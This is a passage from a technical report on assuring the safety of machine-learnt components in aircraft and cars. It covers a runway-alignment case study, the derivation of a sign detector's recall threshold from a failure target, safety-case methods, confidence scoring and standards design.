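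| Incident reporting | Failures and near misses reach someone who can investigate | Deadlines, independent analysis and a fix for every unit in use | Accepted in aviation, partial elsewhere |
| Retirement | The operator knows when to stop using the model | Withdrawal conditions set in advance, and a replacement | Partial: no agreed rule for when a model is out of date |

Engineers can check some of these items before they collect any data. Agogino and colleagues want requirements to be realisable, so that for every input the environment can produce, some output satisfies all of them. Suppose a low-fuel alert must come on within one second of the fuel dropping below a limit, but only after three low readings in a row. Each requirement is sensible, but if the probe takes one reading a second, no program can meet both when the fuel runs low. Formal analysis tools can find such conflicts automatically.

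For the data, the National Academies committee recommends a catalogue of scenarios with a separate accuracy target for each. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the resulting network tends to be less accurate on rare cases. If one picture in 100 shows fog, a network that is wrong on every foggy picture and right on all the others has an error rate of only 1 percent.

Developers can then use a learning curve, which shows how the error rate falls as they add examples, to estimate how much data each target needs. Suppose the error rate halves each time they quadruple the data, starting from 8 percent with 10,000 pictures. They would reach 1 percent with 640,000 pictures, but 0.01 percent would take 6.4 billion. At some point it is cheaper to handle the remaining errors elsewhere in the system than to collect more data.

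The committee also wants a separate verification team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data. If several teams write requirements independently and largely agree, the requirements are more likely to be right. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all have the same background, since they may overlook the same condition.

The committee wants each learned component to have its own detector for unfamiliar inputs. Testers can measure how well a detector finds the kinds of novelty they already know about, but before release nobody can check whether those kinds resemble what the system will meet in use. This is a good reason for the list to also cover the period after the release decision.

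### A runway system at Level A

Paul and colleagues tried out much of this list on their hypothetical runway-alignment system. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate network, through a filter that is supposed to block unfamiliar pictures. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates, and the autopilot steers.

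The hazard analysis starts with the aircraft. Losing steering or steering wrongly after touchdown could be catastrophic, and either could happen if the networks gave no estimate or a misleading one. The researchers then asked what could make a network do that. They count any output that could contribute to a hazard as a failure, even if it is the kind of occasional error everyone expects from a trained model.

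| What could go wrong | Safeguard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A distorted picture misleads a network | The training data include every known natural variation that affects the output | Variations that nobody has thought of |
| A network receives a picture unlike its training data | The filter blocks the picture | How to define "unlike", and what happens if the filter blocks all three cameras |
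| A network is wrong about an ordinary picture | The flight management system announces a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for 10 cycles in a row | Networks that make the same mistake |

The safety argument has to establish the three Overarching Properties. Intent covers the development data as well as the requirements, and correctness depends on tests with data the developers have not seen. Innocuity is harder to establish because the weights cannot be traced to any requirement. Paul and colleagues therefore require a safeguard for every failure they identify, either in the learned component or in the equipment that uses its output. They admit that it is hard to prove they have identified every failure.

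The third safeguard in the table is weaker than it looks. The network was much less accurate at night, with a mean squared error of 15.7, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. All three networks would operate in the same darkness, and if they shared the same training, they might well make similar errors. If two of them gave matching wrong answers, the flight management system would not report a failure.

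The error score is also hard to relate to safety because it adds the squared error in distance to the squared error in angle. If the units are metres and degrees, 15.7 could mean a typical error of 4 metres with a perfect angle, or 4 degrees with a perfect distance. The sample system requirement does not settle which would be acceptable, because it includes the angle without specifying how accurate it must be and omits the distance. The data come from a simulated camera on the right wing at a single airport, so they provide little evidence about the other two cameras.

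These requirements are only illustrations, and the study's purpose was to improve the argument. Paul and colleagues list the same gaps among their open questions, including how to quantify a model's probability of failure and how to test whether data are representative. Without those measures, a developer can collect evidence under every heading and still not know whether the aircraft is safe enough.

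### From a failure target to a model threshold

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows one way to get such a number. Its example is a hypothetical system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway, so a failed warning counts as minor, and the target is one failure per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment allotted 4 failures per 10,000 flights to missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so the system may miss 2 signs in 10,000.

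The system decides from 12 successive pictures. At 30 knots, an aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop. If the system can see a sign from 85 metres, that leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. A camera that takes ten pictures a second can take 12 in that time.

Suppose the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 pictures. It then misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses each picture with probability p, independently of the others,

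P(sign missed) = the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from 12. This probability reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the system would miss about 1 sign in 20,000. The network therefore needs a recall of at least 90 percent.

The threshold depends on the confirmation rule. Pai does not deal with false alerts, so the last column below assumes a network that wrongly reports a sign in 5 percent of pictures, with errors again independent from one picture to the next.

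| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per picture that meets the target | Chance of a false alert in 12 pictures without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 1 in 5,400 |
| 6 | 12% | 1 in 90,000 |
| 7 | 8% | 1 in 2 million |

Pilots would get a false alert about every two hours of taxiing with the first rule and about every 30 hours with the second. A guideline therefore has to set limits for both kinds of error together, or developers could meet the limit for one kind by allowing more of the other.

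The choice of formula also matters. The earlier assessment used a different approximation and allowed the network to miss 19 percent of pictures under the five-detection rule. That system would miss about 4 signs in 10,000 by Pai's formula, which is twice the target.

Pai also calculates how many test pictures the developers need. The required miss rate of 0.1 is 0.024 below the limit, and Pai uses half of that gap as the margin of error, so ε = 0.012. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test misleads by more than the margin, Hoeffding's inequality gives

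n = ln(2 ÷ 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400 pictures.

This number is manageable, and the steps from the aircraft's safety target to the test set are unusually clear. The weakest step is the assumption that errors in successive pictures are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for the stop signs. Suppose the network misses 5 percent of the pictures of ordinary signs, but one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses every picture of it. The overall miss rate is about 5.1 percent, well under the 10 percent limit, but the network misses at least one sign in 1,000, which is five times the target.

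Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent, but argues that engineers can assume they are when setting requirements, as long as they verify the system on realistic sequences. This argument has a gap, because a network can meet the per-picture requirement and still miss too many signs. Engineers must therefore rely on the verification, which takes more work than one would expect from the 26,400 pictures. By the rule of three, they need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, with no misses, to show that the system misses fewer than 2 in 10,000.

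Under a sensible guideline, engineers would use the per-picture threshold as a training target and accept or reject the system by how many signs it misses. Testing this is feasible for a minor failure, but a target of one miss in 10 million would require 30 million encounters, so the system needs a second warning. If a separate warning based on an airport map fails once in 1,000 times, independently of the network, the network can miss one sign in 10,000 and the system will still meet the target. Engineers can test the network with 30,000 encounters, but they also have to show that the two warnings fail independently.

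Pai's method does not yet cover robustness, or models that estimate quantities instead of answering yes or no. Some of the work has informed the committee writing ED-324.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

Engineers can write down each step of Pai's reasoning in a safety case and check it against experience. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method suits this well because it separates the steps. Chen and colleagues describe five kinds of step, applied here to the sign detector.

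| Step | What it does | For the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim specific | "Rarely misses signs" becomes "misses fewer than 2 in 10,000" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Separate claims for day, night and rain |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | A limit on missed signs becomes a limit on missed pictures |
| Calculation | Supports a claim with arithmetic | The formula that connects the two limits |
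| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | Results on the test pictures |

The developer also has to justify each step with a side claim. In this example, substitution works only if misses in successive pictures are independent. Faded signs are an obvious reason to doubt that, because a system that misses a faded sign in one picture is likely to miss it in the next. Stating the assumption lets a reviewer ask for tests on faded signs instead of having to find the problem in a page of mathematics.

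Assurance 2.0 aims for an assurance case so strong that no credible new information would change the decision it supports. A developer can hardly reach that point before release if the model's detector for unfamiliar inputs has been tested only on known kinds of novelty. Developers can more realistically state in advance which operating data would prove the case wrong. UL 4600 takes this approach for driverless cars, using safety performance indicators.

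For the sign detector this is fairly easy, because airports know where their signs are. After each flight, the operator can compare the system's detections with a map. If a fleet passes 50,000 signs a month, the system should miss no more than about 10. If it misses 25, the claim is almost certainly false, since a system that met the target would miss that many less than once in 10,000 months. The safety case should already specify what happens next, such as switching the system off at night or going back to an earlier version. For a tumour detector, finding the misses would take much longer because the right answer may not be known for years.

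A case can also go out of date when the product changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends assigning version numbers to the assumptions about each component and updating those assumptions whenever the model, its training data or its operating conditions change. It also recommends that components report "unknown" when an assumption fails, so that a simpler, verified controller can take over. The paper offers these recommendations as a research agenda rather than a tested method.

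Keeping a large case current by hand is slow, and Chen and colleagues warn that it leads to inconsistencies. They use spreadsheet templates from which software can draw the argument. Such software could flag every claim that depends on an old test, but a person would still have to judge whether the new test is good enough.

Someone outside the company should also assess its operating data. The National Academies committee calls for an independent body to analyse incidents and a way to make companies fix the causes in systems already in use. It also recommends periodic audits of deployed systems.

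### Can anyone measure confidence in an argument?

A regulator reading a safety case with hundreds of claims might want a single figure for how far to trust it, and several methods produce one. Engineers rate their confidence in each piece of evidence and judge how strongly each claim supports the one above it. Software then combines these ratings into a figure for the top claim.

The confidence calculated for a top claim can depend more on how the software combines reviewers' ratings than on the evidence. Suppose the top claim needs ten supporting claims to be true, and reviewers are 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If the doubts all have the same cause, such as a poor dataset, confidence is 95 percent. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent.

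The amount of work involved is another obstacle. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how long it would take to apply three methods to an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, a typical size for published cases.

| Method | Decisions in a typical case | Decisions in the worst case | Estimated time in a typical case |
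|---|---|---|---|
| Certus, which uses verbal levels of belief | 390 | 10,141 | 13 hours |
| Bayesian networks, which use probabilities | 480 | 971 | 14 hours |
| Dempster-Shafer theory, which rates each claim and the confidence in that rating | 735 | 1,716 | 26 hours |

Diemert and Weber estimated how long each method takes without timing anyone using it. They assumed that each decision about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, and these decisions account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If reviewers spent an hour on each of the 132 pieces of evidence, Certus would take about 134 hours. Diemert and Weber also developed Certus. Its small lead over Bayesian networks depends on their assumption that four steps in five need only a simple rule.

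Even an accurate time estimate would not show that the confidence figures are right. To test them, researchers would need to check, across many safety cases, whether claims rated at 90 percent turn out to be true about nine times in ten. For claims about rare accidents, this could take decades. Until that evidence exists, a regulator would be unwise to set a minimum score, because developers could meet it by adjusting their ratings. Rating confidence may still be useful inside a company, because if one reviewer rates a claim at 60 percent and another at 95, they know to discuss it.

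### Rules or goals, and who should write them

Prescriptive standards specify what developers must do, while goal-based standards specify what they must achieve and leave the method to them. Chen and colleagues complain that prescriptive standards can produce a lot of documents and adapt poorly to new technology. Goal-based standards adapt better, but two companies may choose very different limits, as they could for the stop-sign detector.

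Guidelines can set fixed rules for some items and goals for others. They should require developers to keep test data out of training, record the version of every dataset and repeat the tests on the final hardware. An inspector can check these steps quickly, and there is little to gain from letting each company argue about them. A goal suits architecture better, because a battery and a runway system need different safeguards.

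Acceptance criteria fit neither approach well. A single accuracy threshold for all models would make no sense, but developers who set their own might choose a lenient one. Aviation's minimum performance standards for particular functions offer a possible answer, though Pai notes that they do not address machine learning. A standard for sign warnings could allow at most 2 misses in 10,000, limit false alerts, and require 15,000 encounters spread over many airports, while leaving the choice of network to developers.

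A standard set of test scenarios would work for functions that several companies build and that testers can measure. But developers could tune their systems to fixed scenarios, so the National Academies committee suggests that experts regularly change and randomise them, using recent failures as a guide.

Committees also have to decide what belongs in a general standard. The records, the separation of data and much of the vocabulary could be the same in every industry, which would save work for companies that supply several. Tolerable failure rates would have to vary, since a missed sign matters differently on a taxiway and at a road junction. The timing of official reviews would also have to vary, because the FAA usually gets involved early in development, whereas the American road safety regulator more often does so near the end. A general rule that a regulator must approve the test plan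 before training starts would fit aircraft much better than cars.

TS 22440 is meant to provide a common basis for the standards on cars, machinery and industrial processes. The car and aviation committees were probably right not to wait for it. Most of what is still missing, especially the acceptance criteria, depends on the particular function, so a general standard could not have supplied it.
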